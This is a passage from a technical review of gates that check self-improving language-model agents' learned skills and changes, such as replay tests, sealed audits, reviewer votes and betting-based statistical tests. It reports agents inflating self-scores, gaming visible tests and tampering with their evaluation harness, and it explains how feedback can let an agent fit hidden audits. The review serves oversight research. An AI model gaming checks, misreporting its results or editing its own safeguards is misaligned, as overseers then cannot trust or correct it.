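| Up to 14 combinations on 14 tasks, three times each | up to 588 |
| Total | about 1,100 to 2,100 |

Learning itself took 150 runs per round. The estimate would be lower if the format check rejected many skills first. It would be higher if the gate retested every remaining candidate after each promotion, as such selection procedures normally do.

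Shang and colleagues argue that the gate is a one-time expense, whereas a bad skill does damage in every later run. In round 5, the gated agent used 0.94 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per run, and the ungated agent used 1.19 million. If a replay uses about as many tokens as an ordinary run, this saving would offset the tokens used in five rounds of checking after roughly 19,000 to 36,000 further runs. If failures are expensive, the higher success rate would justify the checking much sooner.

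The comparison also gave the gated agent far more computation than its rival, which could have used the same amount in other ways. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest alternative, retrying. On four groups of web tasks, an agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Retrying helps only if something can recognise the successful attempt. Still, Song and colleagues are right that a self-improving agent should beat an ordinary agent with the same retry budget, and the Tencent experiment doesn't include that comparison.

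It also doesn't measure delay. The gate's decisions came at the end of each round, before the next began, so the agent never had to do a task while a useful skill was waiting for approval.

### Does storing everything help at first and then do harm?

Other experiments mostly agree that selecting experience beats storing all of it, but they disagree about what happens to an agent that doesn't select.

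Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, gave an agent 200 household tasks in a text-based simulation, with and without a test for new lessons. The test, called Anchor, revisits the decision a lesson came from and compares the model's probabilities for each possible action with and without the lesson. It keeps the lesson if it noticeably strengthens a good decision or discourages a bad one. After some early fluctuations, the agent with the test pulled ahead and stayed ahead. It finished with 41% fewer stored lessons, and its success rate over the whole sequence was about 20% higher in relative terms.

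Anchor takes much less computation per lesson than replaying whole tasks, because it needs only the model's response to one past situation. The agent's own model decides which past decisions were good, so Anchor isn't fully objective. It also requires a list of possible actions and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared several filters in agents that query health records, plan driving routes and detect network attacks. The strictest filter stored a record only if the agent's answer matched the known correct answer. This is close to a perfect check of the task's outcome, which few real agents could have.

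The table lists these results alongside those of the Tencent experiment. "No learning" means no memory for the household agent, a fixed set of records for Xiong and colleagues' agents, and three handwritten skills for the command-line agent.

| Agent | No learning | Stores everything | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (Yin and colleagues) | 61% | 73% | 96% |
| Health records (Xiong and colleagues) | 17% | 13% | 39% |
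| Driving (Xiong and colleagues) | 41% | 32% | 51% |
| Network attacks (Xiong and colleagues) | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| Command line, round 5 (Shang and colleagues) | 46% | 50% | 72% |

Selective storage gave the best results in all five cases, while storing everything helped in some and hurt in others. A poor filter can also be worse than no learning. When a language model decided which driving records to keep, the agent scored 37%, below the 41% it scored with its original records.

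Xiong and colleagues also found that errors spread from record to record. Their agents tended to copy the answers in similar past records, so one wrong answer led to another, which the agent then stored. To measure the effect, they reran the driving agent, replacing the answer in every record it retrieved with the correct one. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened over time. With strict selection, the agent lagged behind the corrected version at first but caught up after about 2,000 tasks.

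Song and colleagues report the clearest independent case of performance rising and then falling. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of 450 software tasks and tested it along the way on the first 50 tasks and on 50 it had never seen. With two existing memory systems that kept adding lessons, the agent's scores improved at first, then fell below its scores without memory on both sets. Song and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but the decline resembles the one at Tencent, and their test covered many more tasks.

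Several smaller results complicate the picture:

- In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, a skill library that nobody pruned still improved performance by an average of 2.1%.
- *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found only a small loss when agents updated their memories freely on new tasks: performance on old tasks fell from 83.9% to 81.6%.
- *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a benchmark in which skills that models wrote for themselves lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points.
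- A gate doesn't guarantee steady progress either. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software learned with held-out tasks as a gate. It improved from 66% to 80% by round 2, then fell to 75.5% in round 3.

Storing everything is therefore risky, but a later collapse is not inevitable.

### When the agent keeps rewriting its lessons

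An agent may also revise its old lessons whenever it learns something new, to keep its memory short. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) that these revisions can ruin the memory even when all the experience is correct.

They used puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule that transforms coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of them without memory. The experimenters then gave it the correct solutions, had it update its lessons after each puzzle, and went through the set ten times. Its accuracy on the same 19 puzzles fell to about 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the detailed results show that it is the accuracy.)

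Some of that fall probably occurred because the experimenters chose puzzles that the model had just solved, perhaps partly by luck. On a wider set of 33 solvable puzzles, GPT-5.4 without memory averaged 58.5% over ten runs. With memory, it scored 55.1% after the first pass and 38.5% after the tenth. The choice of puzzles can't explain the decline between passes.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the agent could do at each update, then tested it on 50 new puzzles. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of them.

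| How the agent updates its memory after each puzzle | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the full solutions and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Song and colleagues also found that rewriting lessons can hurt performance. On web tasks, their agent scored 64.2% without memory, 70.1% when it only added lessons, and 54.6% when it could also rewrite them. So a designer can avoid much of this damage without testing any lessons, by forbidding edits and keeping the original records. But full records keep growing and eventually become too long for the model to read.

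The 20-point gain from hiding earlier lessons is better evidence of inheritance than the rollback at Tencent, because the experimenters changed only what the agent could see while writing lessons. But the gain disappeared when the agent updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of after each one. The Tencent agent wrote its skills in five large rounds, so inheritance may have mattered less there than Shang and colleagues think.

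When the agent was free to rewrite, waiting to update also improved its final score, from 43.2% when it updated after every puzzle to 59% when it waited for 32 puzzles. Zhang and colleagues think a larger batch makes it easier to see which examples belong together. But they found that mixing different kinds of task in a batch made lessons worse, so a designer who delays updates should probably also group similar tasks.

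### Too many skills, or too many bad ones?

The ungated agent had far more skills than the gated one, which may have contributed to the decline that Shang and colleagues blame on defective skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports an experiment in which a model chose the right skill 92% of the time from a library of 64, 78% from 128 and only 64% from 256. The ungated agent's decline began somewhere between 105 and 141 skills, about where one would expect the size of the library to cause errors even if every skill were sound.

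Other evidence makes library size a less convincing explanation. In *Skill-Use* (2026), performance fell mostly between one skill and ten, usually because the model then used no skill at all, and it changed little between ten and 30. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) built its skills from human-made material, and performance kept rising until the library held about 200 skills. In *Selm* (2026), expanding the library from five skills to ten left accuracy at 17.5%. Accuracy reached 30% in the next stage, when the system added two skills and marked down four that had performed badly.

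The Tencent experiment did not test an agent with 37 skills chosen at random from the 179 unchecked ones, which could have separated the two explanations. If that agent did nearly as well as the gated agent, which also had 37 skills, simply limiting the number of skills would provide most of the benefit without thousands of replays. The nearest comparison is the ungated agent in round 1, which solved 48% of the tasks with 35 skills, while the gated agent solved 72%. This suggests that skill quality matters a lot, although the gated agent had five rounds of experience to choose from.

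## Can an agent be trusted to check its own improvements?

The Tencent gate used tasks the experimenters had set aside and scoring programs the agent had not written. Outside a benchmark, someone has to write those tests, and the agent is an obvious candidate because it already writes tests as part of its work. But if the billing agent wrongly believes that due dates count only working days, it will build that belief into both its code and its tests, so the faulty code will pass.

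In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents can give themselves very high scores for programs that barely work. A hidden test helped, but in their best-controlled comparison most of the benefit came from keeping the old version whenever a new one failed the agent's own tests.

### High marks for bad play

Guo and colleagues asked language models to write programs that play Atari games. Each agent started with a weak program and a first set of tests. In each of ten rounds, it read its code, tests and test results, and could then rewrite the program and the tests. The researchers measured the final program's true score over 30 complete games that the agent never saw. Conditions in these games also differed, for example with "sticky" controls that sometimes repeat the previous move.

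Seven models each tried five games without any gate. All 35 agents gave themselves final scores of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of their programs scored below random play. Qwen3.6-Plus did worse than random play in all five games while giving itself between 0.92 and 0.96. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in Seaquest, although its program scored zero.

The count of 15 programs below random play slightly overstates the failure, because six of them played Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the worst possible score is −21. In the other four games, 9 of 28 programs fell below random play. The self-scores didn't help identify the programs below random play, averaging 0.93 for those 15 and 0.92 for the other 20.

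Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one and then overwrote it. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5. One DeepSeek-V4-Flash program reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, though it passed nearly all of its tests throughout.

The experiment was somewhat unfair to the agents, because they could not know that the final games would have different controls. A human programmer who tested only the normal controls might have been surprised too. The gap between self-score and true score therefore comes partly from unfamiliar conditions and partly from poor self-testing.

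Merely seeing the tests can also lead an agent to misjudge its own improvements. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study in which agents optimised code against visible tests while the researchers kept other tasks hidden. The visible score improved without any improvement on the hidden tasks in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts at algorithm problems.

Selecting agents by score doesn't always make them more likely to game it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote its harness, and the system selected new versions by a numerical grade. On 38 test cases of a kind not used for selection, the share in which the agent gamed its score fell from 55% to 39% and then to 32%. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the decline.

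### The limit set by the evidence

However clever a gate is, it can only be as good as its evidence. As before, let it accept good changes with probability $\alpha$ and bad ones with probability $\beta$. Its false-rejection rate is then $1-\alpha$ and its false-acceptance rate is $\beta$. (Guo and colleagues count a change as bad only if it makes the agent worse.) They show that

$$(1-\alpha)+\beta \;\ge\; 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-).$$

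Here $P_+$ is the probability distribution of the evidence when a change is good, and $P_-$ is the distribution when it is bad. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes good changes from bad ones.

The gate decides from the evidence, so "the gate accepts" is one of the events that the distance covers. Therefore $\alpha-\beta$ can't exceed the distance, and rearranging gives the inequality.

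Suppose the billing agent's own tests pass after 95% of good changes and 90% of bad ones, and the gate decides using only that result. The distance is 0.05, so the rates of rejecting good changes and accepting bad ones must add up to at least 95%. If the gate accepts every change that passes, it rejects 5% of good changes and accepts 90% of bad ones. If the owner allows it to accept at most 10% of bad changes, it must reject at least 85% of good ones.

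Suppose the owner has a hidden test that passes 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. The distance is then 0.70, and the gate can reduce its errors to rejecting 10% of good changes and accepting 20% of bad ones.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality applies to every gate, including those with hidden tests, and doesn't prove that self-written tests are bad evidence. An agent that wrote thorough enough tests could separate good changes from bad ones very well, so the case against self-testing has to rest on experiments.

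### How SEAL decides

Guo and colleagues call their gate the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. (It has nothing to do with the weight-changing system of the same name.) It uses a sealed audit, a test that the agent can neither write nor see, and that returns only accept or reject. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. The system makes basic validity checks and rejects the submission if it fails them.
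3. The system runs the agent's tests and records the self-score. The agent can use these tests for debugging, but they don't affect the decision.
4. The system plays a fixed set of hidden games with both programs. The incumbent gets an average score $b$ and the candidate gets $c$.
5. The system accepts the candidate if

$$c \ge b-\max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho|b|).$$

6. After an acceptance, the new program and tests replace the old ones. After a rejection, the agent goes back to both old versions.

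The two constants, $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$, allow for chance. With invented values of $\delta_{\min} = 0.5$ and $\rho = 10\%$, the margin for an incumbent that scored 14 would be 1.4, so the gate would accept any candidate that scored at least 12.6.

SEAL therefore accepts a candidate program unless it scores clearly worse than the current one. This makes SEAL less likely to reject a good program after an unlucky game, but small losses can accumulate because each candidate is compared only with the current program. Ten successive drops of 10% would take the score from 14 to below 5 without any rejections. Guo and colleagues' rule doesn't prevent this, though a designer could add a comparison with an older version.

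### Why the audit returns a single bit

An agent can gradually fit its program to hidden test games without seeing them if it receives an exact score after each attempt. It can make small changes and keep the ones that raise the score.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how limiting the feedback from a test limits the risk that an agent overfits to it. If the test's answers so far contain $k$ bits of information, at most $2^k$ different histories could have led to the agent's next proposal. If the chance that the test badly misjudges a proposal chosen in advance is $p$, the chance that it badly misjudges the one the agent arrives at is at most $2^k p$.

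Ten accept-or-reject answers allow 1,024 histories, so if $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about one in a thousand. A single score with 1,000 possible values carries about as much information as the ten answers together. Even with only one accept-or-reject answer per round, the bound exceeds 1 after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing, although the real risk may still be small.

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tested secrecy separately with an automated attack on a hidden set of 200 examples. The attacker saw only the released scores and could make 8,000 queries. When it received raw scores, its apparent improvement exceeded its true improvement by 3.24 on average, about twice the 1.64 that measurement error could explain. This happened in all 20 runs.

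The attack stayed below the limit in all 20 runs when Mittal and Gupta rounded the scores, released only one score, or drew a new subset of examples each time. It also failed against the method from Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015), which protects competition leaderboards from repeated submissions. Even raw scores were safe when the test had 3,200 examples or more. But the attack used thousands of queries against a small prediction task, and an agent that gets ten answers has far less opportunity.

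### Breakout with the audit open and closed

Guo and colleagues ran six models on Breakout, three times each. These are the average true scores at the end:

| Model | No gate | Self-tests, keeping the old version after a failure | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
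| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Every model did better with SEAL than without a gate, and the average rose from 9.1 to 21.5. Guo and colleagues also tried two rules that left the agent in charge of its tests. One let the agent make the tests stricter but never weaker, though an agent can easily write stricter tests of the wrong situations. The other required the agent's program to beat a trivial program. Under each rule, four of the six models did worse than with no gate.

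The benefit extended to other games. In 12 comparisons on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Space Invaders, SEAL did better in nine and worse in one. The other two were ties, both at Pong's worst possible score.

Revealing the audit scores lowered the average from 21.5 to 15.4. No model did better with the scores revealed, which fits the theory. The size of the effect is uncertain because Doubao accounts for about 60% of the difference, and its three SEAL runs were as much as 52 points apart. Without Doubao, the averages are 18.8 with the scores hidden and 15.9 with them revealed.

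### How much comes from keeping the old version?

In those experiments, some agents made more proposals than others, so they may have done better simply because they had more chances. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a pilot with four models in which each gate received the same number of candidates.

| Model | No gate | Self-tests, keeping the old version after a failure | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
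| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average drop from best to final | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

SEAL gained 7.7 points over no gate, and self-tests with retention gained 6.2 of those points without a hidden audit, so retention explains most of the gain here. The agents' best programs averaged between 14 and 16 points under all three arrangements, but the agents without a gate failed to keep them.

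This is some evidence against the claim that self-written tests are useless. The self-test gate rejected an average of four candidates per run, which evidently kept some good programs from being replaced. It's unclear how much the tests themselves contributed, because nobody tried rejecting candidates at random and keeping the old version.

The two experiments also had different results. In the larger one, the five models with complete data averaged 9.6 with self-tests and retention, 9.8 with no gate, and 21.6 with SEAL. Retention alone didn't help there; the gain came from the hidden audit. The pilot had the fairer design but covered fewer models. SEAL had the highest average in both, so the hidden audit probably helps, but its advantage over the simpler gate could be anywhere from slight to very large.

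SEAL can accept a worse program and then keep it. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its gate accepted two early programs and then rejected all 19 later candidates. The second accepted program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8.

The later candidates scored only 5.7 to 8.0 on the audit, so rejecting most of them was probably correct. But the agent stayed at 13.8 for the rest of the run, and 19 identical rejections gave it little information about what to change. The unprotected agent recovered to 18.1 but finished at 12.2. Saving every old program wouldn't have fixed SEAL's mistake either, because the audit ranked the better program below the worse one.

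### Tests that the agent runs but cannot rewrite

An agent can do much of the checking itself if it has reliable instruments. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent edits its own weights and decides which changes to test. For each test, the edited and unedited versions do the same tasks with the same random seeds. The agent then receives the difference in their results, the margin of error, and a plain warning when the difference could be noise.

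In one run, the agent identified a weakness but edited the wrong part of itself. On its second try, it made the change in the wrong direction. It then reversed the change and submitted the result only after five clear tests and a confirmation. The measurements let it catch mistakes that a test based on the same mistaken idea would have missed.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) gives agents still more freedom by letting the evaluators evolve too. The system promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against an external standard, which keeps the agents and evaluators from drifting away from that standard together.

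Such protections matter most for agents that can edit their whole harness, which may include the code that records their scores. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to audit public runs of self-improving agents. The model flagged edits that compromised evaluation or other safeguards in every system they examined, although it makes mistakes.

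### Asking other models to vote

If a hidden test isn't available, an owner can have several models review each lesson. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such process, called Execute-Distill-Verify. Two different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four records and writes one to three lessons. The first two models then vote separately, and a lesson enters memory only if both approve.

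Zhu and colleagues want to prevent an agent from storing its own error as advice. For example, an airline agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent concludes that its steps were in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. A model that had attempted the task differently might notice the rule.

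Nobody reruns the task to see whether a lesson helps, so the vote is an opinion about the evidence rather than an objective check. Voting did improve results, though. The strongest competing method in these tests had one model make four attempts and compare them.

| Test | No memory | Four attempts by one model | Execute-Distill-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, tasks seen while building the memory | 76.4% | 82.3% | 86.6% |
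| Customer service, new tasks | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Tool use, tasks seen while building the memory | 51.6% | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| Web navigation, tasks seen while building the memory | 3.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% |

An agent that wrote lessons from single attempts, without any review, scored 76.5% on the new customer-service tasks, practically the same as an agent with no memory.

The lessons produced most of the benefit even without the vote. On the retail part of the customer-service test, the score rose from 82.2% without memory to 87.1% with lessons but no vote, and to 88.6% with the vote. Adding a similar vote to the rival method raised its score by only 0.4 points. When one model filled every role in Execute-Distill-Verify, the score was between 86.6% and 87.1%, so using different models may also have helped.

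Building the memory took 1.85 times as many tokens as writing lessons from single attempts, and the vote accounted for about 5% of that total. The finished memory then reduced tokens per task by 21% compared with no memory. Reviewing lessons by vote takes much less computation than the Tencent gate's replays.

Zhu and colleagues also asked people to label a pool of proposed lessons, of which 80% were correct. One reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other approved 32%. Requiring both to approve a lesson reduced this to 12%, but it also reduced the share of correct lessons accepted from about 90% with either reviewer alone to 82%.

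The information limit implies that a gate that accepts 82% of correct lessons and 12% of wrong ones must have evidence with a distance of at least 0.70. Without a hidden test, the reviewers separated good lessons from bad ones as well as the hypothetical audit did for the billing agent. The task probably made this easier, because customer-service agents have written rules that a reviewer can compare with a lesson, whereas the Atari agents had to discover what worked.

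Correcting a wrong lesson can be better than rejecting it. Zhu and colleagues took cases in which the agent retrieved a wrong lesson, and ran the agent 60 times with each version of its memory. The agent repeated the error in 50% of runs with the lesson in place, 30% with it removed, and 20% with it corrected. A gate that can only accept or reject lessons cannot achieve the further reduction from 30% to 20%.

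### When do two votes count as two?

A second vote helps most when the reviewers make different mistakes. If the two reviewers in the retail experiment had erred independently, both would have approved 0.40 × 0.32, or 12.8%, of the wrong lessons. They both approved 12%, so their mistakes look almost independent. But Zhu and colleagues don't report the number of lessons in the pool, and 12% of the wrong ones could be only a few lessons.

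Other models share many more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their errors with trusted answers. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes contain roughly as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4. They were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

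*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern across many more models. In one large set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

A correlation that strong would have more than doubled the errors in the retail experiment. If the reviewers' approvals of wrong lessons had a correlation of 0.56, both would approve about 26% of those lessons instead of 12%. Choosing models from different companies is therefore no guarantee of independence. The billing agent's owner could measure it directly by giving both reviewers a set of lessons known to be wrong and counting how often they approve the same ones. (Even then, an attacker could write a lesson designed to fool both.)

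Using both strong and weak models as reviewers can help, since Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones. But the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time. When every reviewer must approve a lesson, a weak reviewer also rejects many good ones, so the agent learns less in exchange for more independent review.

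## How much evidence does it take to accept one change?

Even with a good test, the owner has to decide how large a difference in score is enough to accept a change. Suppose the billing agent repairs 12 of the 20 old bugs without a new note and 13 with it. The note may have helped, or the agent may have been lucky on one bug. The most common rule is to keep any change that raises the score, which would include this note.

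*PACE* proposes a stricter rule, which accepts a worthless change at most 5% of the time. The rule works well for large improvements, but small ones can take hundreds of test tasks to confirm, and a gate with fewer tasks will usually reject them.

### Why "keep it if the score rose" accepts noise

Two versions of an agent usually get the same result on most tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe a case in which both versions wrote programs for 40 problems. The candidate did better than the incumbent on four problems, worse on two, and the same on the other 34. Its average score was 64.5%, against 60.5% for the incumbent, so the simple rule of choosing the higher average accepted it. But on 300 separate test problems, the candidate scored 67.0% and the incumbent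 75.1%.

The change was an instruction to finish once the agent's program would pass the first example in the problem statement. In one test problem, the program had to find the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year of a given length, with two days off in every seven. The first example was a year of exactly two weeks, which the candidate's program handled correctly. But the program ignored leftover days when calculating the largest number, and it failed four of its five tests.

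Six untied problems are weak evidence. If the candidate had been exactly as good as the incumbent, each untied problem would have been a coin toss, and the candidate would have won at least four of the six 34% of the time. Even a worse candidate, which wins only 40% of untied problems, would pass 18% of the time. (These percentages are a separate calculation and don't come from the paper.)

A self-improving agent also makes many such comparisons on the same tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways this leads to false acceptances. The gate may pick the best of several candidates, which favours the luckiest. It may run for many rounds, which gives worthless candidates more chances to pass by luck. If each had a 34% chance of passing, for instance, the gate would accept about ten of 30. The agent may also design later candidates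 around earlier results, so that they fit those particular tasks.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated the last problem by letting an agent use the same 20 questions both to propose and to test changes. Its score on those questions eventually rose by 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, its score rose by 5.1 points in the first round and then fell, ending 2.2 points below where it started.

One of the accepted changes stored a question about a Lady Gaga album together with its answer, so the agent got that question right from then on. But a test question about a South Korean band's debut album retrieved the same memory, because both questions contained the word "album". As a result, the agent read different paragraphs and missed one it needed. On the full test set, 13 results got worse and none improved.

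People have seen this in other kinds of machine learning for years. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to Kaggle competitions, where entries often did noticeably worse on a fresh test set than on the one competitors had used repeatedly. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that harness changes developed on a set of command-line tasks carried over poorly to other tasks from the same benchmark.

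Reusing a test set does much less damage when the set is large. When Sun and colleagues reused 2,000 examples for 200 rounds, the simple rule overstated a final gain of seven points by only 0.4 points. Few agents have test sets that large, because each task requires a full run of the agent.

### How PACE decides

PACE treats the comparison as a series of bets on the candidate:

1. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same task.
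2. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the task.
3. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate succeeds, and by 0.5 whenever only the incumbent succeeds.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

In general, if the gate bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its stake each time, the update after an untied task is

$$E \leftarrow E\,\bigl(1+\lambda(2w-1)\bigr),$$

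where $E$ is the stake and $w$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. PACE normally uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

Running both versions on the same tasks removes one source of luck, because neither version can get an easier set. Ignoring ties loses no evidence, since a task that both versions solve doesn't favor either one.

Eight straight wins are enough, because they raise the stake to $1.5^8$, or about 25.6, while seven raise it only to 17.1. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins, and one with three losses needs 13. The program-writing candidate had four wins and two losses, which would leave a stake of about 1.3. Even if all four wins had come first, the stake would have peaked at 5.1, so PACE would have rejected the candidate.

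This rule is demanding for the billing agent, because a candidate must repair at least eight of the twenty old bugs that the current agent can't repair.

### Why the limit is 5%

Suppose the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so it wins at most half of the untied tasks. If it wins exactly half, the average factor is

$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.5)=1.$$

The bet is then fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the stake shrinks on average.

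Now imagine that an owner tests 1,000 worthless candidates and gives each a stake of one dollar. The total starts at $1,000 and can't be expected to grow. Every candidate that the gate accepts holds at least $20 when it is accepted, so on average the gate can accept no more than 50 of them, or 5%. For a single candidate,

$$20\cdot\Pr(\text{accept})\le\mathbb{E}[\text{final stake}]\le 1.$$

Ville's inequality implies that a threshold of $1/\alpha$ limits the chance of accepting a worthless candidate to $\alpha$, so a threshold of 100 would limit it to 1%.

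This argument holds however often the gate looks at the results. An ordinary significance test lacks this property, because its 5% error rate assumes that someone fixes the number of tasks in advance and looks once. Suppose a gate instead applies an ordinary sign test after every untied task and accepts the candidate the first time the test passes. By the twentieth untied task, it has accepted a worthless candidate about 10% of the time, and the figure keeps rising as testing continues. (This too is a separate calculation.)

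*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews a family of tests that remain valid even when the results are checked continuously. The idea is much older than language-model agents, and *PACE* claims only to have applied it explicitly to an agent's decision to accept a change.

A test based on betting can also continue later, because a bettor may always go on betting with whatever money is left (*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, 2019). If the billing agent runs out of old bugs with a stake of 8, its owner could store the note and resume the test when new bugs arrive. PACE rejects a candidate when its tasks run out, but the mathematics would allow it to pause the test instead, which is often better than losing a good change.

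### The price of a small gain

The number of tasks that a candidate needs depends on how often it wins. Stakes multiply, so their logarithms add. If the candidate wins a share $p$ of untied tasks, the logarithm of its stake grows on average by

$$g=p\ln 1.5+(1-p)\ln 0.5$$

per untied task, and the stake takes roughly $\ln 20/g$ untied tasks to reach 20.

The table applies this formula and converts untied tasks into total tasks by assuming that 85% of tasks are ties, as in the program-writing example. The figures are a new calculation from PACE's rule, not results from the paper.

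| Share of untied tasks won | Factors for a win and a loss | Untied tasks needed | Total tasks needed | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 and 0.5 | 8 | about 55 | 15 points |
| 80% | 1.5 and 0.5 | about 16 | about 110 | 9 points |
| 70% | 1.5 and 0.5 | about 40 | about 270 | 6 points |
| 60% | 1.5 and 0.5 | stake tends to shrink | – | 3 points |
| 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | about 150 | about 1,000 | 3 points |

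The usual bet is too large for a candidate with a win rate below about 63%. One win and one loss together leave the stake at 75% of its previous value, and such a candidate doesn't win often enough to make up the difference. A candidate that wins 60% of untied tasks is a real improvement, but its stake would have less than an even chance of reaching 20 even with unlimited tasks. Since tasks are limited in practice, the gate will usually reject it.

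Betting a fifth of the stake instead of half solves this problem, but confirming a three-point gain then takes about 1,000 tasks, and the billing agent has only twenty bugs. Each task requires running the candidate and, unless the owner has saved the incumbent's results, the incumbent too.

The number of ties matters too. If only half the tasks were ties, 150 untied tasks would require just 300 tasks in total. But a 60% win rate would then mean a true gain of ten points. For a small gain and a well-chosen bet, the total is roughly

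$$N\approx\frac{2d\ln(1/\alpha)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $d$ is the share of untied tasks and $\Delta$ is the true gain. Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of tasks if $d$ stays the same. Sun and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for the smallest gain that their own gate can reliably detect.

A cleverer test can't avoid this cost. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower limit for every test that caps false acceptances at $\alpha$ however often one looks, and that is certain to detect a real gain eventually. Applied to wins and losses, their result says that such a test needs on average at least

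$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p\ln(2p)+(1-p)\ln\bigl(2(1-p)\bigr)}$$

untied tasks. At $\alpha=0.05$, that is about 36 tasks for a 70% win rate and 149 for a 60% win rate. PACE's usual bet is therefore close to the best possible at 70%, and the smaller bet is almost exactly the best at 60%.

An owner doesn't know the win rate in advance, so choosing the bet size takes some guesswork. Gao and colleagues avoid this in their own gate by splitting the stake equally among four bets, each risking a different fraction of its money, from a tenth to three quarters. The stake then grows if any of the four sizes suits the candidate. In the worst case, three of the bets contribute nothing and the fourth has to reach 80 instead of 20, which takes about 50% more tasks.

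### PACE on small models

The experiments in *PACE* used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Each model solved school mathematics problems with a system prompt, and another model proposed one edit to that prompt per round. The gates tested every edit on the same 40 problems. A separate set of 120 problems, which the gates never used, showed whether each accepted edit had really helped.

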